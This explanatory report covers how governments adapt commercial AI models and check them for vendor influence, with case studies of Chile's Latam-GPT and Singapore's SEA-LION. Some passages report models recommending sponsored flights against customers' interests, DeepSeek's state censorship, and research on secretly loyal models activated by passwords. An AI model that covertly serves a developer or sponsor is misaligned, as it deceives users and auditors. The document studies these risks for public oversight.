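# Adapting commercial AI models for public purposes, and checking them for their developers' interests

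## What it means to adapt a commercial model for a public purpose

Adapting a commercial AI model means changing a model that a company has trained, or building software around it, so that it does a job the company did not design it for. Governments, charities and research groups do this to get assistants that suit their own languages, laws and publics. Projects in Latin America, Singapore and the United Kingdom have done so. They adapt existing models mainly to save money, because developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. The company that trained the original model is the vendor, and the body that adapts it is the adapter. The adapter usually wants a socially oriented system, meaning one that serves the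 people it affects and not only whoever runs it or made it.

Judging whether an adaptation has worked means checking both whether the system can do the public job and whose aims it still serves. A benefits assistant could explain every rule correctly and still nudge claimants towards the vendor's paid products, or it could be free of its vendor's influence but useless at explaining the rules.

Performance is the easier half to measure, provided that the adapter measures the whole system. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes two trials in which doctors worked with GPT-4, made by the American company OpenAI. In the first, in 2024, doctors with access to the model scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors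 with conventional resources. The follow-up used the same model but changed the workflow, so that doctor and model assessed each case separately and the doctor then received an AI-written synthesis of the two views. Accuracy rose to 82–85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources.

The other half of the work, checking the model for its vendor's aims, has no such standard. Whoever adapts the model has to decide first which aims to look for, and the vendor may never have written them down.

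### Whose goals count

An AI system can do what its operator wants and still harm other people. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) therefore distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A system is directly aligned when it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of how it affects other people. It is socially aligned when its goals are consistent with the broader goals of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. A phone assistant fails at direct alignment if its owner says "call Jon" at 11 p.m., meaning his brother, and it calls his boss instead. A social network's recommendation model that maximises engagement, and politically polarises users in the process, may fully serve its operator's goals but fails at social alignment. The polarisation is an externality, a harm to people who neither agreed to it nor were compensated for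 it.

Korinek and Balwit use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls a system, and briefly note that different bodies might hold those roles. In adaptation, the roles are always split, because the vendor created the model and the adapter runs it. There are therefore two sets of operators' goals to consider, in addition to the public's.

Giving a model a public purpose and removing its vendor's aims does not by itself make the model socially oriented. Social alignment requires a ranking of outcomes that society accepts, and the economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that no general procedure for combining people's preferences will yield a complete and consistent ranking, short of letting one person dictate. Korinek and Balwit therefore count a system as socially aligned if it respects the rankings on which people broadly agree, and larger groups tend to agree on less. They also warn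 that an altruist who misjudges what society wants becomes a dictator in practice. A ministry or a charity can make this mistake when it adapts a model.

Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, give the developer a place of its own. They describe alignment as a relation between four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. On their account a system is misaligned when it disproportionately favours

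- the assistant over the user or over society,
- the user over society,
- the developer over the user or over society, or
- society over the user, as when a collective goal such as national security unduly limits people's freedom.

Harm that benefits nobody also counts. The word "disproportionately" matters because a company may earn money from an assistant without wronging anyone. Gabriel and colleagues leave what counts as disproportionate to principles that a society reaches through fair deliberation. Most of them worked at Google, so their account of developers' motives comes from inside the industry. In their account, corporations have commercial objectives, states have national priorities, and even independent developers may want to further an ideology or a reputation. Adapting a model adds a fifth party, the adapter, which answers to the public for the assistant's behaviour but controls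 only part of it.

A developer's interests can conflict with the public's, as when a traveller wants the cheaper flight but the company behind the booking assistant earns a commission on the more expensive one. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation on 23 language models from seven families, with 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer. The assistant's standing instructions suggested, but did not require, that it favour sponsoring airlines. Given a cheap unsponsored flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price, 18 of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to customers whose requests hinted at wealth and 49% of the time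 to customers who seemed poor.

The experimenters wrote the commercial aim into the models' instructions, so their result is not evidence of what vendors have trained into the models. It does show that a suggestion the customer never sees was enough to make most of the models recommend against the customer's interest.

### How a model is made, and where a vendor's aims get in

A language model is a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, that turn text into probabilities for what comes next. Developers produce the weights in stages, and a vendor's aims can influence each stage.

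Before training, staff collect and filter the text, choosing which sources to include, how much of each language to use, and what to discard. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the model then learns to predict text from billions or trillions of examples in pretraining, the first and most expensive training stage, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A vendor could use its choice of text to promote a view, but the model can lean towards one even if the vendor doesn't, because the text reflects the norms and omissions of the people who wrote it.

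Post-training comes next and teaches the model how to answer, what to refuse and what character to show. Developers train it on sample instructions with good answers, then reward outputs preferred by human raters or by another AI system applying written rules. A vendor expresses its wishes most directly at this stage. Gabriel and colleagues observe that the written rules are often not public, and that they combine the developer's private decisions with material such as policy guidelines and human rights documents. The raters' preferences can also govern answers to people quite unlike them.

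Post-training alters the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills, and the pretrained model was never neutral. Anyone adapting a commercial model therefore cannot simply remove the vendor's post-training and keep the rest. The common view of post-training as a removable safety layer on a neutral core is one of six misconceptions Lin lists.

The finished model runs inside ordinary software. This software puts a set of standing instructions, called a system prompt, before every conversation, often out of the user's sight. It can also include filters, which block or replace questions and answers, and retrieval, which fetches passages from a chosen store of documents and adds them to the prompt. Whoever runs the software can change all of these without retraining the model, so it matters to an adapter whether an unwanted behaviour comes from the software or the weights. According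 to Lin, some of the political censorship in DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is in the weights, and some is in filters on the company's servers, which interrupt or overwrite answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Someone who downloads the weights avoids those filters but still gets the censorship in the weights.

### Kinds of developer's interest

A developer's interest is any aim of the vendor, its owner or its government that shapes the model's output and that the adapter did not choose. It may be commercial or political, it may be the vendor's own usage policies, or someone may have deliberately hidden it.

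Commercial interests have become easy to see because AI assistants, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, have begun to carry ads. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) documents paid placements in Microsoft's Copilot and in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, as well as a shopping mode in Meta AI. According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), Google reports that it uses the text of the generated answer as well as the user's query when it serves these ads. US senator Edward Markey has questioned seven major AI companies about their safeguards and introduced a bill to ban chatbot advertising to minors. The ads are part of finished consumer products, so a body that rents or downloads the underlying model need not inherit them. It could still inherit something less visible, such as a preference for the maker's products or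 a manner that keeps people talking. Gabriel and colleagues write that developers' incentives may lead systems to pursue aims such as engagement, dependence and the extraction of information.

Political interests belong to an owner or a state. Lin writes that DeepSeek trained R1 under constraints mandated by the Chinese state, and the company's official app refuses sensitive questions or answers them with the party line. An organization adapting the model abroad could easily miss this if its own tests never cover these subjects.

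A company's usage policies set out which requests its models should turn down, partly to prevent harm and partly to protect the company. A public body may share those aims but need different rules. A drug advice service, for example, has to discuss doses that a general chatbot might refuse to mention. If the vendor publishes its rules, in what the industry calls a model spec, those adapting the model can at least read them and object. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* treats such documented directives as overt loyalties, which governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to address.

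People cannot scrutinize a loyalty that is hidden from them. The same paper defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, such as a hostile state or an executive at an AI company, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. A post on the forum LessWrong, *a research agenda for secret loyalties*, adds that somebody must have caused the loyalty intentionally. The loyalty may be active in every conversation or only after a particular password, and the model may take one fixed action or choose whatever would best serve that actor. The post's deliberate cases are experiments in which researchers trained narrow loyalties into models whose weights are public.

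Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a developer intended a model's behaviour. In July 2025, Grok 4, the model of Elon Musk's company xAI, was found to look up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said the behaviour was unintended and attributed it to what the model had learned about its own origin, but a deliberate instruction could have produced the same outputs.

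Some bias comes from the training data and serves no one's interests. Korinek and Balwit describe a developer who wants a résumé-screening system without racial bias and so leaves race out of the training data. The system picks up the bias anyway from names, addresses and schools that correlate with race. An organization adapting a commercial model might have the same problem if it deletes a vendor's name from its own training text, hoping to remove a preference for that vendor.

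Adapters have reason to care about unplanned bias as much as intended influence. A slanted answer is just as bad for a citizen when nobody intended it, and a vendor can honestly deny bad intent while its model has a bias the vendor never noticed. The two problems need different remedies. Better data and ordinary testing have a fair chance of fixing an accidental bias, because nobody has a motive to defend it. An intended influence may return in the vendor's next version, and if someone planted it secretly, they may have designed it to pass the tests an adapter would run.

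### Three routes, and how much each lets an adapter see

An adapter's options depend on whether it rents the model or has the weights. A rented model stays on the servers of the vendor or a cloud company, and the adapter reaches it through an interface. Outsiders can download the weights of an open-weight model, but usually not its training data. With the weights, an adapter can fine-tune the model, which means doing further post-training on its own examples. Sometimes it trains only a LoRA module, a small set of extra weights, and leaves the original weights unchanged. Continued pretraining goes deeper. It resumes the original training in text prediction from the finished weights, using new material such as a large collection in a language that the vendor neglected.

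| Route | What the adapter can change | What it can inspect | What it must pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting, with prompts and retrieval | System prompt, document store, its own filters and surrounding software | Its own prompts, logs and documents; the model only through inputs and outputs | Use of the model for as long as the service runs; staff to build and test the software |
| Fine-tuning open weights | All of that, plus manner of answering, refusals and skill at particular tasks | Weights and internal activity; its own examples; seldom the vendor's training data | Sample answers and people to write or rate them; moderate computing; servers to run the model |
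| Continued pretraining | All of that, plus the model's stock of languages and knowledge | The same, plus the new text that it added | Collecting and cleaning a large body of text; far more computing; usually a new round of post-training; servers |

Renting a model limits performance less than its row in the table might suggest. Lin reports that retrieval improved GPT-4's accuracy on FreshQA, a test of up-to-date factual knowledge, by between 32.6% and 49.0% without changing the weights. Continued pretraining can teach a model far more than fits into a prompt, but it starts from the vendor's weights, so each project has to test how much of the vendor's influence the new text displaces.

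An organisation that adapts a commercial model can use two kinds of test. A black-box test uses only the model's inputs and outputs. A white-box test reads or changes the model's weights or its internal activity as it runs. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) places a firm that deploys somebody else's model between the two, with "grey-box" access to logs, prompts and the retrieval store. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a financial advice firm whose third-party assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can search for a corrupted document or a planted instruction, and can replay conversations through the components it controls. If the cause is poisoned training data, however, the vendor has the evidence. The vendor may also update the model without notice, after which nobody can reproduce the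 earlier behaviour.

More effort only partly overcomes the limits of black-box testing. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that sampling cannot efficiently cover the vast range of possible inputs. Results therefore depend on the techniques testers use to draw a behaviour out, and a clean result is reassuring about the questions tested but much less so about others. Outsiders often get only black-box access to the leading companies' models, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that even this access remains at the developer's discretion.

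Users can evaluate an open-weight model without the developer's permission, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) links the wide adoption of Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek to this independence. But the weights do not include a record of how the model was trained. Dehghantanha and Homayoun count the training data as part of white-box access, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* classes it as "outside-the-box" access, along with source code and internal test results. By Dehghantanha and Homayoun's stricter definition, an organization adapting an open-weight model has only partial white-box access, because it can examine how the model behaves but not the data it was trained on. Fully open models come with their training data, code and training record, and some of their builders argue that public bodies must build such models rather than license a company's.

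## Latam-GPT: what retraining Meta's Llama cost and changed

Latam-GPT is a language model for Latin America and the Caribbean. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) and partners across the region made it by retraining Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta with 70 billion parameters, or weights. CENIA presented Latam-GPT in Santiago on 10 February 2026 and released its weights on 1 June. Its main partners were Chile's science ministry, the development bank CAF, the technology centre Data Observatory and Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to La Opinión's *Lanzan Latam-GPT* (2026), more than 100 professionals and 60 institutions from 15 countries contributed.

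CENIA wanted a model that knows more about Latin America, and it wanted people there to learn how to build one. In Diario Financiero's *Esta semana debuta LatamGPT, el primer modelo de lenguaje creado en Chile*, CENIA's director, Álvaro Soto, called staying out of the technology a poor option. He said only 2–3% of the information in existing models comes from Latin America, where about 8% of the world's people live. He attributed the 2–3% figure to the models' own answers, which are weak evidence because a model has no record of its training data. The launch statement instead used estimates from public web archives, which put Spanish at about 4% of typical training text and Portuguese at about 2%. Both shares include text from Spain and Portugal.

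Omar Florez, who led the pretraining, gave a more technical reason in slides for a 2026 summit in Lima (*Latam GPT*, published by NTT DATA, 2026). Regional names and dialect words appear so rarely in global web collections that a model gets few chances to learn them.

There is some evidence for the gap. For *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, Karmim, Pino and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 23,000 multiple-choice questions about the cultures of 20 Latin American countries, and a similar set about Spain. Two of the team work at CENIA. When they asked the questions in Spanish, every model they tested scored higher on Spain, by 2 to 10 percentage points, though the questions about Spain may have been easier. The best general model, Mistral-large, still answered 85.4% of the Spanish-language Latin American questions correctly, compared with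 82.0% for PatagonIA, a model specialised in Chilean Spanish. They list Latam-GPT in the same comparison but have not yet added its results.

### How CENIA retrained Llama

CENIA started from Llama's base version, which is the model as it stood after pretraining, before Meta's post-training turned it into an assistant. The retraining had three steps:

1. continued pretraining on a general blend of about 240 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one);
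2. continued pretraining on about 60 billion tokens of higher-quality text and question-and-answer material;
3. supervised fine-tuning on sample instructions and answers.

Florez's slides also list a later stage of training on preferred and rejected answers, but CENIA's model card, the description published with the weights on Hugging Face, mentions only the steps above. Other groups have also used continued pretraining on Llama models. Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025) applied it to the older Llama 2 in *Curió-Edu 7B* and describe it as an efficient alternative to full retraining.

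The 300 billion tokens amount to about 230 billion words. They came partly from universities, national libraries and parliaments, and included much material that web crawlers had never collected. La Opinión reported that contributors gave explicit permission and that the team removed personal data and toxic content. Soto said that the training text was almost exclusively Latin American. Karmim and colleagues describe it more cautiously, as Spanish, Portuguese and English text with a significant portion from the region. Florez also mentions synthetic text in a slide presentation. According to the model card, a data catalogue will follow, which should show the proportions.

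LatamGPT's page *LATAM GPT* describes a model "built entirely in the region". The work was done there, but it started from the weights of Llama, which Meta had already trained on about 15 trillion tokens. CENIA's text therefore makes up about 2% of the finished model's total training data.

### What the computing cost

Engineers estimate the computing needed for training with a simple rule:

FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

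A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. For Latam-GPT's continued pretraining, with 70 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the estimated total is 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹), or 1.26 × 10²³ FLOP.

| Training run | Tokens | FLOP | Multiple of the adaptation |
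|---|---|---|---|
| Latam-GPT's continued pretraining | 300 billion | 1.26 × 10²³ | 1 |
| The team's from-scratch alternative | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 6.7 |
| A 70B model on about as much text as Llama 3.1 | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 50 |

Florez compared the adaptation with the 2-trillion-token run, and on that comparison CENIA saved 85% of the computing. But a model trained that way would have been trained on less than a seventh as much text as Llama, and would probably have been much weaker. Matching Llama's training from scratch would have taken 50 times the computing CENIA used. In the slides, the adaptation costs $360,000 and the 2-trillion-token run $1.2 million. At those prices per operation, training on 15 trillion tokens would cost between $9 million and $18 million.

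Florez's time estimate in the slides, 6 days on 128 Nvidia H200 chips, is harder to accept. Each chip would have to perform about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, nearly twice the H200's peak of about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ for dense 16-bit arithmetic, the usual format for this kind of training. Real runs also fall well short of the peak because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% of the peak, the job would take about 29 days.

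The slip may come from using Nvidia's advertised speed for the chip, about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which applies only when half of the numbers are zero and the chip can skip them. Dividing by that speed gives 5.8 days for the adaptation and 38 days for the from-scratch run, close to the 6 and 39 days in the slides.

AWS gave a different figure at the launch, where Rafael Mattje, its technology lead for southern South America, said the company had cut the training time from 25 days to 9. He did not give the number of chips. Training for 25 days on 128 chips would mean running them at 46% of their peak speed, which is believable. Finishing in nine days would require more chips or a faster number format. Even the 256 chips mentioned as an option in the slides would have to run at 64% of their peak.

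The dollar estimate seems more credible than the time estimate. If 128 chips ran for 6 days, $360,000 would work out to about $20 per chip per hour. If they ran for 29 days, it would be about $4, which is a more plausible rental price.

The press reported the project's cost as a larger sum, $550,000. According to Diario Financiero, this was direct funding, mainly from CAF and CENIA's own resources, and AWS's computing credits came separately through Data Observatory. Interesante's *Can Latin America Build Its Own ChatGPT?* gives an unconfirmed figure of $2 million for those credits. The $360,000 is therefore not simply part of the $550,000, and the two sums together don't give the full cost either.

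The $360,000 covers one pass over the text, but not failed runs, fine-tuning, evaluation, or gathering and cleaning the data. The $550,000, divided among 100 people over the three years of development, comes to about $1,800 per person per year, so the partner institutions must have paid most of the salaries, along with the cost of preparing the collections they donated.

Running the model costs money too. The weights alone need about 140 gigabytes of memory, and the model card recommends several high-memory chips. CENIA did not open a public chat service at launch because it lacked the infrastructure. At the end of October 2026, TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026) reported that Microsoft would give CENIA $250,000 in credits for computing and operating needs on its Azure cloud, where the model already runs. The credits can be used until February 2027 and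 equal almost half of the original direct funding. CENIA plans to train later versions at Chile's University of Tarapacá, which has spent about $5 million on a cluster of H200 chips.

### How new training damages old skills

A model that continues training on new text can lose abilities it had before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Training adjusts the model's weights so that it predicts the new text better. Those weights also hold its older knowledge, and nothing in the procedure protects that knowledge unless the new text exercises it. For example, a model trained for weeks on parliamentary records may get worse at algebra.

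Developers have two main ways to limit the damage. The first is to lower the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the weights. At a high rate, the model learns the new material faster, but more of the old is disturbed. According to Florez's slides, Meta's pretraining used a peak rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which fell almost to zero by the end. CENIA had to raise the rate again for the model to learn much from the regional text. The team compared rates of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶.

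The second method is replay, which mixes some text like the original training data into the new text. CENIA's team replayed scientific and technical text. The slides label replay only for the two lower rates, so the comparison cannot separate its effect from that of a lower rate.

Replay works best when the developer has the original training data, and CENIA did not have Meta's. The American research institute Ai2, which has also built on Llama 3.1, writes in the model card *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 70B SFT* that the size and composition of Meta's training text are unknown. CENIA therefore had to guess which material would best protect Llama's abilities. The Portuguese project described in the *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026) avoided this problem by choosing a base model whose original training mixture it could reuse.

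Florez reports that in at least one run, the builders saw accuracy on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, fall from 73% to 63%. He presents this as an example of catastrophic forgetting but does not say whether the released weights show the same drop, so the result may come from an early experiment. The starting score is also lower than the 79.3% usually quoted for the Llama base model, which suggests that the team used a different version of the exam or ran it differently.

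### Independent tests

CENIA released the weights without benchmark results. Vladimir Araujo, a language-model researcher who knows some of the project's members, then ran his own tests in Spanish and published the results in *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn't)* (2026). He compared Latam-GPT with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, Meta's own assistant version of Llama, and with two newer models less than half its size, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B.

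| Test, in Spanish | Questions | Latam-GPT | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-ProX (academic reasoning) | 11,759 | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 250 | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
| EQ-Bench (emotional reasoning) | 168 | 69.0 | 75.4 | 78.1 | 77.7 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 2,742 | 51.2 | 50.4 | set aside as faulty | 52.0 |
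| CHOCLO (Latin American culture) | 104,847 | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Trueque (Latin American culture) | 500 | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |

CENIA made both cultural tests. It generated the CHOCLO questions from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, and drew the Trueque questions from six months of chats with Latin American users. Another AI model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether each answer matched the reference answer.

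On CHOCLO, Latam-GPT beat Llama by 1.9 points, or about 2,000 questions. With so many questions, the lead is unlikely to be due to chance, and it held at every level of difficulty. It is still a small gain from training on 300 billion tokens, and Latam-GPT got about 60% of the questions wrong. Outsiders also cannot check whether the training text contained the facts from which CENIA built the test, because that text remains unpublished.

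Latam-GPT scored 2.6 points higher than Llama on Trueque's 500 questions, a gap that could easily be chance. Gemma scored nearly 13 points higher than Latam-GPT, which chance would not easily explain. Araujo argues that Gemma and Qwen trail on CHOCLO because their training never included the regional facts. The Trueque result does not fit that explanation well, since Gemma did best on questions that real users in the region had asked. Strong general training seems to give a model a good deal of regional knowledge, though perhaps not the obscure facts that CHOCLO covers.

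The fall of nearly 16 points on MMLU-ProX does not measure how much Latam-GPT forgot during CENIA's retraining, because Araujo compared it with Llama Instruct rather than with the base model from which both were made. Meta made Llama Instruct by giving that base its own post-training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* describes. Latam-GPT never went through that post-training. In what appears to be an earlier version of the post, *Local Knowledge at a Price* (2026), Araujo wrote that Latam-GPT scored below "its own base model", but the later version makes clear that he had tested Llama Instruct.

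The gap could come from continued pretraining, weaker fine-tuning at CENIA, Meta's better post-training or a mixture of these. Araujo suspects continued pretraining, because Meta's post-training raised Llama's MMLU score only from 79.3 to 83.6 and so probably explains only a small part of the 16-point gap. That argument assumes that CENIA's fine-tuning did no harm. Fine-tuning can damage a model or leave it answering in the wrong format, and MMLU-ProX counts only answers that match exactly. A discussion on Latam-GPT's Hugging Face page concerns a bug that makes the model repeat a formatting marker in a loop. On HeadQA, which does not use exact matching, Latam-GPT did as well as Llama. This only weakly supports the formatting explanation, because the same test gave Gemma an implausibly low score.

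CENIA could resolve most of this by releasing the model from after continued pretraining but before fine-tuning. Testers could then compare the Llama base, that intermediate model and the finished one to see at which stage the scores fell. So far the project has published only the finished model and a small tool for scoring text. Until it releases more, Araujo treats forgetting as a hypothesis, though the team's own 10-point fall makes it the most likely one. The 1.9-point cultural gain has the same weakness, since it is also measured against Llama Instruct rather than the base.

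CENIA never promised that Latam-GPT would be a better general model. According to La Tercera's *LatamGPT*, CENIA's manager, Rodrigo Durán, acknowledged at the launch that it was weaker at complex reasoning, but claimed that it answered more accurately and made up less about Latin American culture, literature and public policy. CHOCLO gives modest support to the claim about culture. Araujo did not test public policy, the subject that matters most to a government.

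### Whether to train a model or collect data

Araujo doubts that the weights are the project's most valuable product. He argues that a retrained model inherits the original's limits, and Llama 3.1 dates from 2024. Gemma and Qwen are about two years newer, and both outscore Latam-GPT by 30 points or more on academic reasoning. By the time a regional project finishes adapting one model, companies have released better ones. A well-chosen collection of regional text does not go out of date in the same way, and developers can use it with any model.

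He suggests that a service could use the collection for retrieval, put worked examples in the prompt, or lightly fine-tune a newer model. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025) describes a version of the last option, with separate LoRA modules for each country's slang and institutions, such as Argentina's tax filings or Chile's public health insurance. Each module would take days to train instead of months. Brookings also warns that fine-tuning keeps the base model's cultural biases and its way of splitting words into tokens.

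Latam-GPT's results give Araujo's argument some support. If a model still gets 60% of regional questions wrong after continued pretraining on regional text, supplying the relevant passage with each question looks like a more dependable way to get the facts right. Retrieval helped GPT-4 in this way in the results that Lin cites, but Araujo did not test it on Latin American questions. The obvious experiment is to rerun CHOCLO on Gemma with access to CENIA's collection, but nobody outside the project can do that until CENIA publishes the collection.

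Retrieval is less useful for understanding how a Chilean teenager writes than for answering a question about a Peruvian dish, because no single passage captures a whole dialect. It also needs the source text to be available whenever the service runs. A library that allowed CENIA to train on its archive may not have agreed to let a chatbot show passages from it to the public.

The finished model is only part of CENIA's case for training. Soto told La Tercera that relying entirely on foreign developers in an uncertain world was a little naive. He uses "technological sovereignty" to mean having enough skill and ownership to take part in decisions about AI, not isolation. Durán wants the model to outlast changes of government and argues that its openness makes it easier to trace, which should help citizens trust it. Araujo agrees that the project built real training capacity in the region and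 that benchmark scores do not measure this.

The gain in skills is real, but the gain in independence is smaller. Meta supplied the original weights, and the model was trained on Amazon's cloud and now runs on Microsoft's. Tech Policy Press' *LatamGPT navigates the gap between regional aspiration and market realities* describes a promise of sovereignty that has run into a consolidated global market. The cluster at Tarapacá would reduce the project's reliance on cloud companies but not on another developer's base model.

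On present evidence, a ministry that only wants accurate answers about its own country would do better to collect good data and connect it to the strongest open model available. A region that also wants engineers who have trained a large model has to train one, and $360,000 of computing is a low price for that experience.

### What Meta's licence still binds

Latam-GPT remains subject to the Llama 3.1 Community License, the contract under which Meta lets others use the weights. The licence allows changes and commercial use, but its conditions pass to everyone who receives a derived model. Recipients must include a copy of the licence, display the words "Built with Llama" and follow Meta's acceptable use policy. A derived model's name must begin with "Llama", and CENIA's release is officially named Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when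 Meta released Llama 3.1 need separate permission. If a user breaks the terms, Meta can end the licence, and the user must then delete the weights.

A health ministry that builds on Latam-GPT has to follow Meta's use policy, although most public services would have no trouble complying. Diario Financiero understated these conditions when it described the model as completely free and open source, with restrictions only for large companies that want to use it commercially at scale. Meta cannot switch off or alter weights the ministry has already downloaded, so the ministry is safer from sudden changes than it would be with a rented model. CENIA's text collection does not derive from Llama, so the project could publish it on whatever terms its contributors accept.

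By starting from the base version, CENIA also avoided the training in manner and refusals that Meta gave to Llama Instruct, but it kept whatever Meta's selection of pretraining text had put into the weights. The fine-tuning may have brought in other influences, because developers often use a commercial model to write their sample answers, and CENIA has not yet described where its sample answers came from.

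Durán claims in El Español's *Latam GPT se hace realidad* (2026) that the regional text reduces the model's English-speaking bias. CENIA has published no measurements to support this. The model card warns in general terms that the model may reproduce biases in its data, and promises a technical report on the training and evaluation. No such report appears to have been published, nor has any test, by CENIA or by outsiders, of whether Latam-GPT favours Meta, its products or its political positions. CHOCLO and Trueque test the model's knowledge of the region, not whether its answers favour a particular side. Anyone with enough computing power could test the public weights for bias towards Meta. Comparing the answers with those of the Llama base would show whether the retraining had weakened any such bias or left it in place.

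## SEA-LION: Singapore's changes of supplier

SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network) is a family of language models from AI Singapore, the country's national AI research programme. Unlike CENIA, which retrained a single Llama model, AI Singapore has changed its starting point several times. It trained its first models itself in 2023 and has since built on weights from Meta, Google, Alibaba and the Swiss public project Apertus. An organisation that can switch vendors is less dependent on any one of them, but it has to repeat part of the work with each switch.

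The Singapore government funds SEA-LION through a two-year, S$70 million (about US$51 million) programme, according to *National Multimodal LLM Programme* by IMDA, the state's media and technology regulator. The money also covers MERaLiON, a second national model that specialises in speech, as well as computing and training for researchers. IMDA does not say how much goes to SEA-LION. In *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, Tan (2025), a senior minister of state, called SEA-LION a base model for the region rather than a frontier model.

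### From its own models to other companies' weights

In *SEA-LION*, its web page for version 1, AI Singapore wrote that existing language models show strong bias in cultural values, political beliefs and social attitudes, and blamed training text that comes disproportionately from rich Western societies. Leslie Teo, who leads the work, told Computer Weekly that Southeast Asian content made up 0.5% of Llama 2's training data and 13% of SEA-LION's. Meta had also not disclosed the sources of Llama 2's data, so anyone who built on the model faced a copyright risk.

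The team therefore trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters from scratch, on 980 billion tokens in 11 languages. It also wrote its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because the usual ones suited English. AI Singapore (2024) released the training text, code and weights, so version 1 was a fully open model. The 7-billion-parameter assistant scored 91 out of 100 at recognising sentiment in regional text, compared with 74 for GPT-4. On MMLU, an academic exam in English, the underlying model got 26.9% right, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing.

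Version 2 started from Meta's Llama 3, and version 3 from both Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2. SCB 10X's *From Labs to Nation-Scale AI Products* (2025) summarises a talk in which Teo credited continued pretraining on open models with lower costs and less catastrophic forgetting. The claim about forgetting is odd, since a model trained from scratch has no earlier skills to lose. The saving is easier to confirm. The team's paper *SEA-LION* reports 200 billion training tokens for version 3, of which 55% were in regional languages, 25% in English and 20% computer code. That is about 110 billion regional tokens, close to version 1's 127 billion, calculated as 13% of its text. By the rule used for Latam-GPT, the training took about a quarter of the computing used for the original 7-billion-parameter model, because Meta and Google had already done the general training.

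| Version | Starting model | Training added | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 (2023) | None | 980 billion tokens, from scratch | Bias and scarce regional text in existing models |
| v2 | Llama 3 (Meta) | Continued pretraining | Lower cost; strong open models to build on |
| v3 | Llama 3.1 (Meta) and Gemma 2 (Google) | 200 billion tokens, then post-training | The same; Gemma 2 also for its vocabulary |
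| v4 (2025) | Gemma 3 27B (Google) | About 500 billion tokens, then post-training | Images, long documents, wide language coverage |
| v4 (2025) | Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | About 100 billion tokens and 8 million question-and-answer pairs | Support for over 100 languages; reasoning |
| v4.5 (May 2026) | Qwen3.6-27B (Alibaba) and Gemma 4 E2B (Google) | Distillation from stronger models | Better command of regional languages and cultures |

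The team was still worried about other people's values when it began using their models. SEA-LION now builds on models from the American West Coast and China. In Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2*, William Tjhi of AI Singapore spoke of models that reflect the worldviews of both places.

### Alibaba joined Google instead of replacing it

AI Singapore's *SEA-LION v4*, the official list of downloads, contains models built on Gemma and Qwen but none built on Llama. Press reports of a switch in November 2025, most plainly TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025), were therefore about half right, because the newer versions dropped Meta's model but did not move entirely to Qwen. The Gemma model came first, in August 2025, and the main Gemma and Qwen models have about 1,300 recent downloads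 each. The list also includes a small model built on Apertus.

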